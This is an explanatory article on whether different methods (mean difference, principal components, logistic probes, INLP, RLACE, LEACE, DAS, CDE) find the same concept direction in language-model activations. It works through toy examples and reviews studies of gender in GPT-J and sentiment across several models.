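# Do different methods find the same concept direction in a language model, and does it stay the same across layers?

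## What a concept direction is and what it means for two to agree

A concept direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as gender, sentiment or truthfulness. Researchers use these directions to detect a concept while a model runs or to change what the model writes. Of the many methods for finding a concept direction, two may give nearly the same direction or two that are almost perpendicular. How to interpret either result depends on what the direction is used for and exactly what is being compared.

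### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It begins by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

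new vector = old vector + output of the attention block + output of the feedforward block

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward block works on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

Each layer therefore adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. The open model GPT-J has about six billion parameters, 28 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, according to its model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. A text of ten tokens thus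 produces 280 activations, or more than a million numbers.

Information that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so it at least makes sense to ask whether a concept has the same direction at layer 10 and at layer 20. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect gender to be stored in the 1,507th number of the list. If it has a simple location at all, it is more likely to be a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of all 4,096 numbers.

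### The linear encoding of concepts

The idea that concepts have such locations is older than today's models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that, in the word vectors of an earlier kind of network, the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman", so adding a single gender vector to "king" led roughly to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from there to its current form, the linear representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

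The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features and is probably false, since researchers have found concepts with other shapes, such as the circle in which several language models arrange the days of the week. The weak form covers only some features, and Lee and colleagues object that it is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted as a feature it doesn't cover. They would tie each claim to a particular model, a place in that model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. This is sensible because studies can define the same concept differently. For gender, one study used noun pairs such as "king" and "queen", and another used sentences about a nurse whose sex the text leaves open. Directions from those two studies could differ without either method being at fault, because they may not be directions for the same thing.

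Fabien Roger gives a cleaner example, using GPT-J and pairs of texts such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". Two texts that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the concept are called a contrast pair. Here, the model is more likely to predict "pink" after the first text and "blue" after the second. Both texts end in "is", so any difference between their activations at that last token must have come from "her" and "his" through the attention blocks.

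Fabien Roger also defines what it would mean for a direction to encode gender at some layer. Every activation splits into a part along the direction and a remainder in the other 4,095 dimensions. The part along the direction should depend only on gender, and the remainder only on other things. The two remainders in a contrast pair should then be equal, or differ only in ways that the later layers ignore. Much of the work on concept directions uses a less demanding definition.

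### Reading, steering and removal

A researcher can use a direction in several ways, which a toy model with two numbers per activation can illustrate. Let the direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Let the activation be (5, 5) for the "her" text and (2, 1) for the "his" text.

| Operation | Formula for an activation h | Result for the "her" text |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | score = d · h | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 |
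| Steering with strength −3 | h − 3d | (3.2, 2.6), which has score 4 |
| Ablation | h − (d · h)d | (0.8, −0.6), which has score 0 |
| Directional patching from the "his" text | h − (d · h)d + 2d | (2, 1), which has score 2 |

Reading a concept means projecting the activation onto the direction, which measures how far the activation extends along it without changing the model. The "his" text scores 2, so a threshold of 4.5 would separate the two texts. A probe is a linear classifier that reads a concept from activations in this way, using its weight vector as the direction.

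Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, whatever the activation was before. Researchers differ on how to set the size of the added vector. For example, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) makes it proportional to the length of the activation.

Ablation removes the component along the direction, or fixes it at a neutral value such as its average over a dataset. In the toy model, this leaves the "her" and "his" texts with the same activation, (0.8, −0.6), so no later layer could distinguish them. Directional patching replaces the component with the one from another input. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used it to test sentiment directions. In the toy model, patching turns the "her" activation into exactly the "his" activation, because the two differ only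 along d. In a real model, the activations also differ in other ways, and the test is whether patching still switches the model's prediction from "pink" to "blue".

Patching has an advantage over steering because it inserts a component the model itself produced for some text, whereas strong steering can push an activation outside the range that ever occurs. Tigges and colleagues raise this concern about their own steering results. But Fabien Roger notes two ways patching can misjudge a direction. A direction that carries gender gets a perfect score even if it also carries much else, and a pair of texts that differ in more than gender makes a good direction look worse than it is.

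One direction may not be best for all of these purposes. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) separated three meanings of "linear representation": that the differences between pairs like "king" and "queen" all lie along one line, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector changes the concept and nothing else. They proved that the three are connected under certain assumptions. The proof covers only the final layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, but researchers mostly look for concept directions in the middle layers.

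In practice, one operation can succeed where another fails. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 2-2B-it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, and so did the mean difference (the average activation for one kind minus the average for the other). But steering with the mean difference made the model refuse fewer questions and make up more answers. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a milder failure in a Gemma model making gambling choices. A probe could detect whether earlier gains and losses were already settled, but steering along the corresponding direction did not reliably change the risks the model took.

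Steering can also work where reading fails. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered six models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though applying the model's own output matrix to the unsteered activations did not recover the right answer at any layer. This test is stricter than training a probe, and a small nonlinear classifier did recover the answer in five of the ten. No decoder that Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five.

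A direction can also work for steering without fully working for removal. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a direction that reliably switches a model's output from one language to another when researchers add it. Ablating it does not fully erase the language, presumably because the model also encodes the language elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues sort such results by whether they show that information is present in an activation or that later layers use it. Reading an activation can only show that the information is present. Testing whether later layers use it requires an intervention. In a study that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites, Yanai Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find a feature's direction, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

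### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The usual measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For two vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

and for unit vectors it is just the product u · v. Suppose a second method, in the toy model above, returns e = (0.8, 0.6) in place of d = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Had the method returned (0.8, −0.6), the cosine would have been 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, a right angle. A cosine of −1 means opposite directions.

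In a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as GPT-J, nearly all pairs of random directions are within a few degrees of perpendicular, unlike in two dimensions. To see why, suppose we pick two random unit vectors in d dimensions and rotate the space so that one of them lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of a coordinate is 1/√d. For GPT-J, this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

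A cosine of 0.3 between two gender directions in GPT-J would therefore be about 19 times the chance level, too large to be plausibly explained by coincidence. But the directions would still be about 73 degrees apart, and steering one unit along one of them would move the activation only 0.3 units along the other and 0.95 units perpendicular to it. Both descriptions are correct, so the same number can sound like agreement or disagreement depending on which one a paper reports. Galeone and colleagues report both when they compare a direction in Gemma that detects invented things with one that produces refusals. The cosine was 0.12, which is six times the chance level for 2,304 dimensions and an angle of 83 degrees.

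A higher cosine than random vectors would have is only weak evidence that two directions agree, because real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions. The ordinary cosine is also only one possible measure. Park and colleagues show that training does not determine a unique way to measure angles in a model.

### Three different comparisons

Researchers use cosines in at least three comparisons, and a statement such as "the gender direction is not stable" could refer to any of them.

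Comparing two methods at one layer, on the same data, tests whether they find the same direction. Most of the dispute over concept directions is about whether they do.

Comparing one method's directions at two layers instead tests the model. A method could work perfectly at both layers and still return two different directions, because the layers in between have added to the residual stream and the later layers may use the concept in another form. A low cosine between the two directions is therefore not evidence against the method. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists drift across layers among the ways real models depart from the ideal.

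Running one method on two samples of data at the same layer, then comparing the two directions, measures noise. When the samples are two halves of one dataset, the result is called split-half agreement. This comparison should come first, because if a method's directions barely match between samples, they can't be expected to closely match any others. Randomness in the method can also make the directions differ, even on the same data. Fabien Roger found that RLACE, a method that looks for the direction whose removal most impairs linear classifiers, gave different results between runs.

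### Why the answer matters

Researchers often take a direction found for one purpose and use it for another. Probes began as a diagnostic tool, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have since turned them into safety monitors. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some now run in production to catch misuse, largely because they reuse activations the model computes anyway and so add little computation. Sadeghi and Becker observe that steering methods often use a probe's direction too. This reuse is harmless if all good methods find the same direction. Otherwise, a direction that works very well for monitoring may have little effect when used for steering, or may push the model the wrong way, and a direction from one layer may be useless at another.

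Researchers have defended three views about concept directions. The first is that each concept has a single direction at each layer, which every good method approximates with some error. The second is that detecting a concept and changing it are different problems, and the best direction for one is not the best for the other. The third is that many unrelated directions work equally well, so a low cosine between two of them does not show that either is wrong.

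## How each method computes a direction

Some methods must return the same direction because their formulas are algebraically equal, while others must return different directions even with unlimited data. The cosine similarity between two methods' directions is hard to interpret without knowing which case applies. The methods fall into three groups, depending on whether they start from activation statistics, a classifier, or the model's output.

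To illustrate the formulas, suppose that each activation has two coordinates and that half of the texts contain the concept. Within each half, the activations are normally distributed, and the two coordinates have standard deviations of 4 and 1 and are uncorrelated. The within-class covariance is therefore Σ = diag(16, 1), a matrix with the two variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The concept raises the average of the first coordinate by 4 and that of the second by 1, so the mean difference is Δμ = (4, 1). Each shift equals one standard deviation, so both coordinates are equally informative about the concept.

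### Averages, principal components and clusters

The mean difference needs only two averages:

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept. For contrast pairs, μ₁ − μ₀ equals the average of the differences within pairs. Sadeghi and Becker note that, up to scale, this vector is both the steering vector of contrastive activation addition and the direction other researchers have used to control refusals.

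Everything that differs systematically between the two sets of texts ends up in the mean difference, whether or not it belongs to the concept. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, make this point about correct and incorrect computer programs, which may also differ in length or formatting. The mean difference also ignores how widely the activations spread, which matters for detection. A common measure of detection is the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. For normal distributions with a shared covariance, a direction w has

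AUROC = Φ( w · Δμ / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For w = Δμ in the example, w · Δμ is 17 and wᵀΣw is 257, which gives an AUROC of 0.77. Chance is 0.5.

The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most. It is the unit vector w that maximises wᵀCw, where C is the covariance of all the activations together. The formula doesn't use labels. Tigges and colleagues computed it from the activations of positive and negative adjectives. With two classes of equal size, C = Σ + ¼ΔμΔμᵀ. In the example, C has 20 and 1.25 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its first principal component is about (1, 0.05), with a cosine of 0.98 to the mean difference and an AUROC of 0.76.

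The component follows the first coordinate because that coordinate varies a lot within each class. The cosine is high only because the concept happens to shift the same coordinate. With the same Σ and a mean difference of (1, 4), the cosine would have been 0.33. *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations* (Liang, Dufter and Schütze) illustrates a similar case, in which the first principal component of a set of gendered words does not track gender.

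Taking differences within pairs first can remove much of the unrelated variation. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, did this with ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", in word vectors of 300 numbers. The ten differences were not parallel, because pairs carry different associations and some words have other meanings, as in "to man the station". But one principal component explained most of the variance in the differences, far more than the top component would for ten random vectors, and they used it as the gender direction. Their method finds the unit vector w that maximises the sum of (w · δ)² over all pairs, where δ is the difference within a pair.

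This method can fail if it subtracts the average difference from every δ before computing the component, as in a version that Ribeiro and colleagues describe. If every δ is "with" minus "without", the average difference is the mean difference, so this step removes what all pairs share and keeps only the variation around it. In the example, with texts paired at random, the result would be (1, 0) whether or not the concept affected the activations. Reversing the order of subtraction in half of the pairs avoids the problem, because the average is then close to zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided it by centring each pair on its own midpoint. A principal component also has no natural sign, so a researcher needs some labelled texts to decide which end means "more of the concept".

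K-means clustering with two clusters also uses no labels. It chooses two centres, c₀ and c₁, to minimise the total squared distance from each activation to the nearer centre, and the direction is c₁ − c₀. The resulting split usually separates the activations along the direction in which they vary most, so in the example k-means gives about (1, 0.06), almost the same as the first principal component.

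Liang and colleagues recommend a method with labels, DensRay. It looks for the direction q along which words of different gender are far apart and words of the same gender close together:

maximise (sum of (q · δ)² over different-gender pairs) − (sum of (q · δ)² over same-gender pairs)

DensRay was run on equally many masculine and feminine samples, with its two sums weighted equally. The within-class variation then cancels exactly, leaving a term proportional to (q · Δμ)², so DensRay returns the direction of the mean difference, Δμ. A cosine of 1 between the DensRay and mean-difference directions would follow from this algebra and would not be evidence about the language model.

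### Logistic regression and the discriminant direction

Logistic regression, the most common kind of probe, models the probability that a text contains the concept as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and chooses the weights w and the constant b that make the observed labels most probable. The probe direction is w scaled to length 1.

The discriminant direction, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, has a closed formula. It maximises the squared distance between the class averages relative to the variance within the classes:

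maximise (w · Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw), with the solution w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". In the example, the solution is (4/16, 1/1) = (0.25, 1). Both coordinates now contribute equally to the gap between the classes (0.25 × 4 = 1 × 1), as they should because they are equally informative. The AUROC rises from 0.77 to 0.84, the highest any score can reach on these distributions.

The cosine between the discriminant and the mean difference is 0.47, an angle of 62 degrees. The cosine between the discriminant and the first principal component is 0.29. These are the directions the methods would find with infinitely many texts, so they differ because the methods solve different problems, not because of sampling noise.

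Logistic regression finds the discriminant when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. To see why, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two class densities at an activation h. Each density contributes a quadratic term in h, but the shared covariance makes these terms identical, so they cancel. What remains is

log-odds = (Σ⁻¹Δμ) · h + constant

which has exactly the form that logistic regression fits. If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms do not cancel, and logistic regression settles on a linear compromise that need not be the discriminant.

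*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) treats this behaviour as a deficiency. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction, and the statements in a dataset also vary in an unrelated feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression then tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the unrelated feature, which corresponds to the first coordinate in the two-number example. The tilt helps with classifying statements but misleads anyone who wants to know what changes when a statement is true. *The Geometry of Truth* proposes using the mean difference instead, with a covariance correction when the texts to be classified come from the same distribution as the training texts. The corrected version is the discriminant.

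Logistic regression also stops matching the discriminant when there are fewer texts than dimensions, which is common with activations of several thousand numbers. A plane can then almost always separate the training texts perfectly. Once it does, larger weights always improve the fit, so logistic regression has no finite solution without a penalty on the size of the weights. Sadeghi and Becker point out that, as the penalty shrinks, the direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, the one with the widest gap between the two classes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain that this direction can be unrepresentative because only the outermost points of each class determine it. So two studies that both report "a logistic regression probe" may have found quite different directions, depending on the amount of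 data and the penalty.

### A family that joins the two

A single formula connects the discriminant to the mean difference. The discriminant penalises variance within the classes. One can add a second penalty, on the plain length of w, with a weight λ:

maximise (w · Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw + λ wᵀw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives (Σ + λI)w ∝ Δμ, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

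At λ = 0, w(λ) is the discriminant. As λ grows, Σ matters less, and the direction of w(λ) approaches that of the mean difference. When Σ is diagonal, as in the example, each coordinate of Δμ is divided by its variance plus λ. Coordinates with variances far below λ are therefore divided by nearly the same amount, while those with variances far above λ are shrunk much more.

| λ | Unit direction | Cosine to the mean difference | Cosine to the discriminant | AUROC |
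|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.24, 0.97) | 0.47 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 1 | (0.43, 0.90) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 8.5 | (0.84, 0.54) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 100 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| ∞ | (0.97, 0.24) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

In the example, λ = 8.5 is the average variance per coordinate, (16 + 1)/2. At this value, the formula gives equal weight to the actual covariance and to one with the same total variance spread equally in every direction. The resulting direction is already within 19 degrees of the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker, who use this family to compare detection with steering, measure λ in units of the average variance because the same raw value has different effects in different models. The average is about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model.

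Adding λ also helps when there are fewer texts than dimensions, because the estimated Σ then has no inverse but Σ + λI always does. In that case, as λ approaches zero, w(λ) turns toward the part of Δμ that lies in directions where the training texts do not vary within their class, rather than toward the true discriminant. Along that part, all training texts with the concept get one score and all those without it get another. This perfect separation is due as much to the small number of texts as to the model.

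### Methods that remove a concept

Another way to find a direction is to ask what one must delete to stop a classifier from working. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier for the concept and take its unit weight vector w.
2. Ablate every activation along w.

The loop ends when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common class. One round is rarely enough. In the example, if the first classifier finds the discriminant, removing that direction only reduces the distance between the class averages from 4.12 to 3.64, and a new classifier still reaches an AUROC of 0.75. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report that INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds for gender in a standard set of word vectors.

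INLP returns a list of directions that are perpendicular to one another by construction. Only the first is an ordinary probe direction. Finding several perpendicular "gender directions" this way does not show that the model stores gender several times, because each round may be recovering the part of a single mean difference that the previous round left behind.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed removing Δμ instead, in a single step, and called this Mean Projection. It makes the two class averages equal. In the example, this immediately lowers the AUROC of any linear score to 0.5. They acknowledge that a few outliers can shift an average a lot, and offer a more robust version based on a multidimensional median, which takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

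*LEACE* (2023) proves that equal class averages are necessary and sufficient for linear removal, meaning that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. The proof that they are sufficient is short. The average score of a class is the score of its average activation, so classes with the same average activation have the same average score. For any convex loss, which includes the usual ones for training classifiers, scores that vary around that average cannot have a lower expected loss than a constant score equal to it. The result is about convex losses, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that AUROC is a different measure, for which equal averages do not guarantee a value of 0.5 in general. They do in the example, because both classes are normal with the same covariance.

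The theorem also clarifies what RLACE, the adversarial method, is looking for. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up two optimisations against each other:

min over classifiers θ, max over projections P, of the classifier's loss on the projected activations Ph

Here P deletes a fixed number of directions, often just one. The set of such projections is hard to search, so RLACE searches a larger, convex set that also contains their weighted averages. It alternates between a gradient step that improves the classifier and one that makes the classifier's task harder. The best classifier's loss cannot exceed that of a constant guess, and the theorem in *LEACE* shows that a projection raises the loss to that level only if it makes the class averages equal. With two classes and one direction to delete, the exact solution is therefore to delete the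 mean difference. In practice RLACE stops at an approximate solution, which may be why Fabien Roger got different directions from repeated runs.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues solved the problem exactly for linear regression. Let X be the matrix of activations, centred on their average, and y the list of labels. RLACE's adversarial solution is Xᵀy, and the first direction that INLP removes is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. With two classes, Xᵀy is proportional to the mean difference, and (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy is proportional to the discriminant, because including the gap between the classes in the covariance changes the discriminant's length but not its direction. So INLP and RLACE start from opposite ends of the family w(λ), although both aim to remove a concept.

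The method that *LEACE* introduces, least-squares concept erasure, uses both ends at once. Among all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that make the class averages equal, it picks the one that changes the activations least. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the concept there, and undoes the rescaling. With two classes, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* observes, this removes at most one direction in the rescaled space. Written out in the original space, the formula becomes

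h → h − Δμ · [w · (h − m)] / (w · Δμ), with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where m is the average of all activations. LEACE reads the concept along the discriminant and subtracts along the mean difference. In the example, its average squared change to an activation is 12.75, compared with 19.4 for Mean Projection. There is no single "LEACE direction" to compare with other methods. A paper that reports one has to specify whether it means the direction for reading or the one for subtracting, and in the example these are 62 degrees apart.

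LEACE deletes far fewer dimensions than INLP when a concept has many classes. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to remove part-of-speech information with 18 categories from one layer of the BERT model, while INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds without removing all of the information.

### Directions defined by the model's output

The remaining methods depend on what the model does with an activation, so the example also needs an output. Suppose the concept is gender and the later layers are linear, so that the model's score for "she" minus its score for "he" is g · h, with g = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the two texts in each contrast pair differ by exactly Δμ. The output gap between them is then g · Δμ = 3.2.

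The simplest choice is to subtract two rows of the model's output matrix, the vector for "he" from the vector for "she". This requires no texts at all. It describes how the last layer turns activations into words, and nothing guarantees that earlier layers store gender in the same way. The gradient takes the intervening layers into account:

w ∝ gradient of (score of "she" − score of "he") with respect to h

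The gradient is the direction in which a very small change to the activation most raises the score of "she" relative to "he". After the last layer, it equals the difference of output vectors, apart from the effect of a final normalisation step. In the example, the gradient is g, regardless of Δμ and Σ. Its cosines of 0.78 with the mean difference and 0.92 with the discriminant depend on the g chosen for the example, and another choice could give very different values.

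An optimised steering vector extends this idea to larger pushes. Gradient descent adjusts a vector v of fixed length so that adding it to the activations makes some target text as probable as possible:

maximise the sum of log p(target text | h + v) over the training prompts

This gives the average gradient when v is very short, but the later layers may respond nonlinearly to a longer v, so the best v can point in a different direction from the gradient. The objective doesn't require v to resemble a difference between real activations.

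Distributed alignment search (DAS) optimises directional patching rather than steering. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) replaced earlier searches over hand-picked sets of coordinates with a learned rotation. DAS rotates the activation h to z = Qh, replaces one or more coordinates of z with those from another input, rotates back and runs the rest of the model (notation from *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2025). Gradient descent adjusts Q to make the output match what it should be if only the concept had changed. The share of correct outputs on new pairs of inputs measures success. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form, in which any learnable invertible function can replace the rotation.

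When DAS swaps a single coordinate, it yields a single direction d. The version that Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment maximises the difference between the scores of the right and wrong words after patching. This objective has an odd consequence. In the example, patching along d from the "her" text into the "his" text changes the output by

(g · d)(d · Δμ)

Patching along either the mean difference or g gives 3.2, exactly the gap between the two texts. The direction halfway between them gives the maximum, 3.66, or 114% of the gap, so maximizing the objective selects a direction that overshoots. Consistent with this, Tigges and colleagues' DAS direction changed the score difference by about 110% on their toy movie reviews, although real layers are not linear. Patching along the discriminant, the best detector in the example, would give only 56% of the gap.

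Causal Direction Extraction (CDE), which Fabien Roger introduced, penalises overshooting. Let N(A) be the model's probabilities for the next token after text A, and let N_d(A, B) be its probabilities after text B when the component along d comes from A. CDE minimises

KL(N(A) ‖ N_d(A, B)) + KL(N_d(A, B) ‖ N(A))

summed over contrast pairs, with d of length 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when they are equal. It is not symmetric, and Fabien Roger used both orders so as to penalise giving a low probability to a likely token as well as a high probability to an unlikely one. Comparing whole distributions also saved the work of specifying the right answer for each pair. On GPT-J, CDE took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while RLACE usually took a few hours.

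CDE ignores gender information in the activations that later layers do not use, so its direction can differ from that of a probe that uses this information. CDE can also have more than one solution. In the example, the mean difference and g both bring the loss to zero, though they are 39 degrees apart. With 4,096 dimensions and the same single output to match, infinitely many directions would bring the loss to zero. Real training constrains d more, because d has to reproduce the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens for many pairs.

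When a method uses the model's output, the choice of training signal also matters. Fabien Roger also tried a more general method on GPT-2 XL that did not need contrast pairs. He searched for a direction whose ablation made the model worse at choosing between "her" and "his" after openings such as "She forgot", while leaving its predictions on unrelated text intact. The directions he found were never close to CDE's, and they narrowed the gap between "her" and "his" less on new sentences. Roger suspected that the loss carried too little information, and that it rewarded making a few right answers extremely unlikely instead of removing gender.

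## The view that good methods find one direction

If a concept has a single direction at each layer, methods that do well on a demanding test should find similar directions, and methods that do badly should find directions further from these. Two early studies, one of gender and one of sentiment, reported roughly this pattern. Their models are small by current standards, but together the studies are the strongest evidence for the view.

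### Gender in GPT-J

Fabien Roger, of the auditing organisation SaferAI, published the gender experiments in mid-December 2022, in *Extracting and Evaluating Causal Direction in LLMs' Activations*. He wrote five sentence patterns for finding directions and eleven for testing them, with many ways of filling in the words. The training sentences had the form "She took" or "He took", and the model should then predict "her" or "his". Some test sentences were harder, such as those about a favorite color, or "Arden loves to dance, but", where the model has to guess a pronoun from a stereotype. Other test sentences were in French, though all the training sentences were in English.

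He ran every method separately at five of GPT-J's 28 layers and scored the directions by directional patching. The score compares the log probability of a word such as "pink" in three runs of the model:

success = (patched run − "his" run) / ("her" run − "his" run)

Suppose "pink" has a probability of 1 in 100 after the "her" text and 1 in 10,000 after the "his" text. If patching the "her" component into the "his" text raises the probability to 1 in 1,000, the success rate is 50%.

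Ordinary probes failed this test. Their directions did almost as badly as two crude alternatives, the gradient and the difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". RLACE, the adversarial removal method, did fairly well. Unlike the probes, it generalized to the harder sentences and to some extent to French. CDE, Roger's method, did slightly better than RLACE.

Two results suggest that CDE had found something the model uses and had not merely fitted the test. First, it worked only in the middle layers, whereas a direction that just swapped one pronoun for another should also work near the input or the output. Second, it failed on some concepts. For example, a direction for the American political left and right, trained on sentences about Republican and Democratic states, did not work well, though Roger had written only a third as many sentences for it.

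The main evidence for a single direction comes from layer 7, where Roger found that a method's success was well correlated with the cosine similarity between its direction and CDE's. He took this as weak evidence that there is only one "good answer", which CDE sometimes finds.

"Weak" seems right to me as a description of the inference only in the sense that the correlation is partly built in.

CDE searches for the direction that patches best, and patching is also the test, so any direction close to CDE's will score nearly as well whether or not other good directions exist. Suppose the later layers are linear and respond only to CDE's direction, and the activations of paired texts differ only along it. Patching along a direction whose cosine with CDE's is c then has c² of the full effect, which is 81% for a cosine of 0.9 and 25% for 0.5. To rule out a second good direction, one would have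 to test many directions far from CDE's and find that they all patch poorly. Roger compared only a handful of methods.

RLACE also adds less independent evidence than it appears to, because its exact solution here is the mean difference. Roger reported in a comment under the post that the two were close in practice. The agreement at layer 7 is therefore essentially between the mean difference and CDE, which optimises a direction on the model's output. This agreement is still informative because CDE never computes an average activation.

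Roger later became less enthusiastic about CDE. It worked much less well on web text in which he had automatically swapped pronouns and names, while ablating the mean difference still worked reasonably well. Ablating the gender direction also didn't consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. Because RLACE gave different directions when he reran it, he thought RLACE's weaker result at layer 7 might be a fluke, and he decided to play down the claim that CDE was better. If GPT-J has a single good gender direction, these results make the mean difference at least as good a candidate as CDE's direction.

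### Sentiment in five models

Tigges and colleagues compared methods more directly. They took the activations of a few dozen positive and negative adjectives, in sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible", after the first layer of GPT-2 small. Five methods gave directions with these cosines:

| | DAS | K-means | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.73 | | | |
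| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.79 | | |
| Mean difference | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.99 | |
| First principal component | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A random direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.024 with any of the five directions. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the five were "noisy approximations of the same singular direction".

The highest number in the table, 0.99, is probably the least informative, because a logistic regression with a heavy penalty on its weights returns the mean difference almost regardless of the model. When the weights start at zero, each positive word pulls them toward its own activation and each negative word pushes them away from its own with equal force. If there are equally many of each, the total pull is along the mean difference, and a heavy penalty stops the weights from moving much further. The penalty has a large effect with a few dozen words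 and 768 dimensions, so the 0.99 may partly reflect how the regression was set up.

The other numbers allow a rough test of the word "noisy". Suppose the mean difference is the true direction, and each other method returns it plus an error of its own. In hundreds of dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular to each other. The cosine between methods A and B should then be close to a product:

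cos(A, B) ≈ cos(A, mean difference) × cos(B, mean difference)

For DAS and k-means in GPT-2 small, the product is 0.87 × 0.83 = 0.72, and the measured cosine is 0.73. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, gives first-layer cosines for four more models, so the same calculation is possible there. It does not report a principal component for two of the models.

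| Model | DAS and k-means, measured | Product | K-means and first principal component, measured | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.55 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.59 | 0.56 | – | – |
| StableLM-3B | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

For DAS and k-means, the product is close to the measured cosine in all five models. But for k-means and the first principal component in StableLM-3B, the measured cosine is much higher than the product, so these two methods agree much more than they would if each were the mean difference plus an unrelated error. This is probably because neither method uses labels and both tend to follow the direction in which the activations vary most. More data would not necessarily remove this shared bias.

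The errors of DAS and k-means may also be systematic rather than noise, despite the good fit. DAS may lean toward whatever the later layers respond to, and k-means toward the largest variation in the data. Two systematic errors in unrelated directions would give the same product as two random ones. To tell these cases apart, one would have to rerun each method on different words and see whether its error changes.

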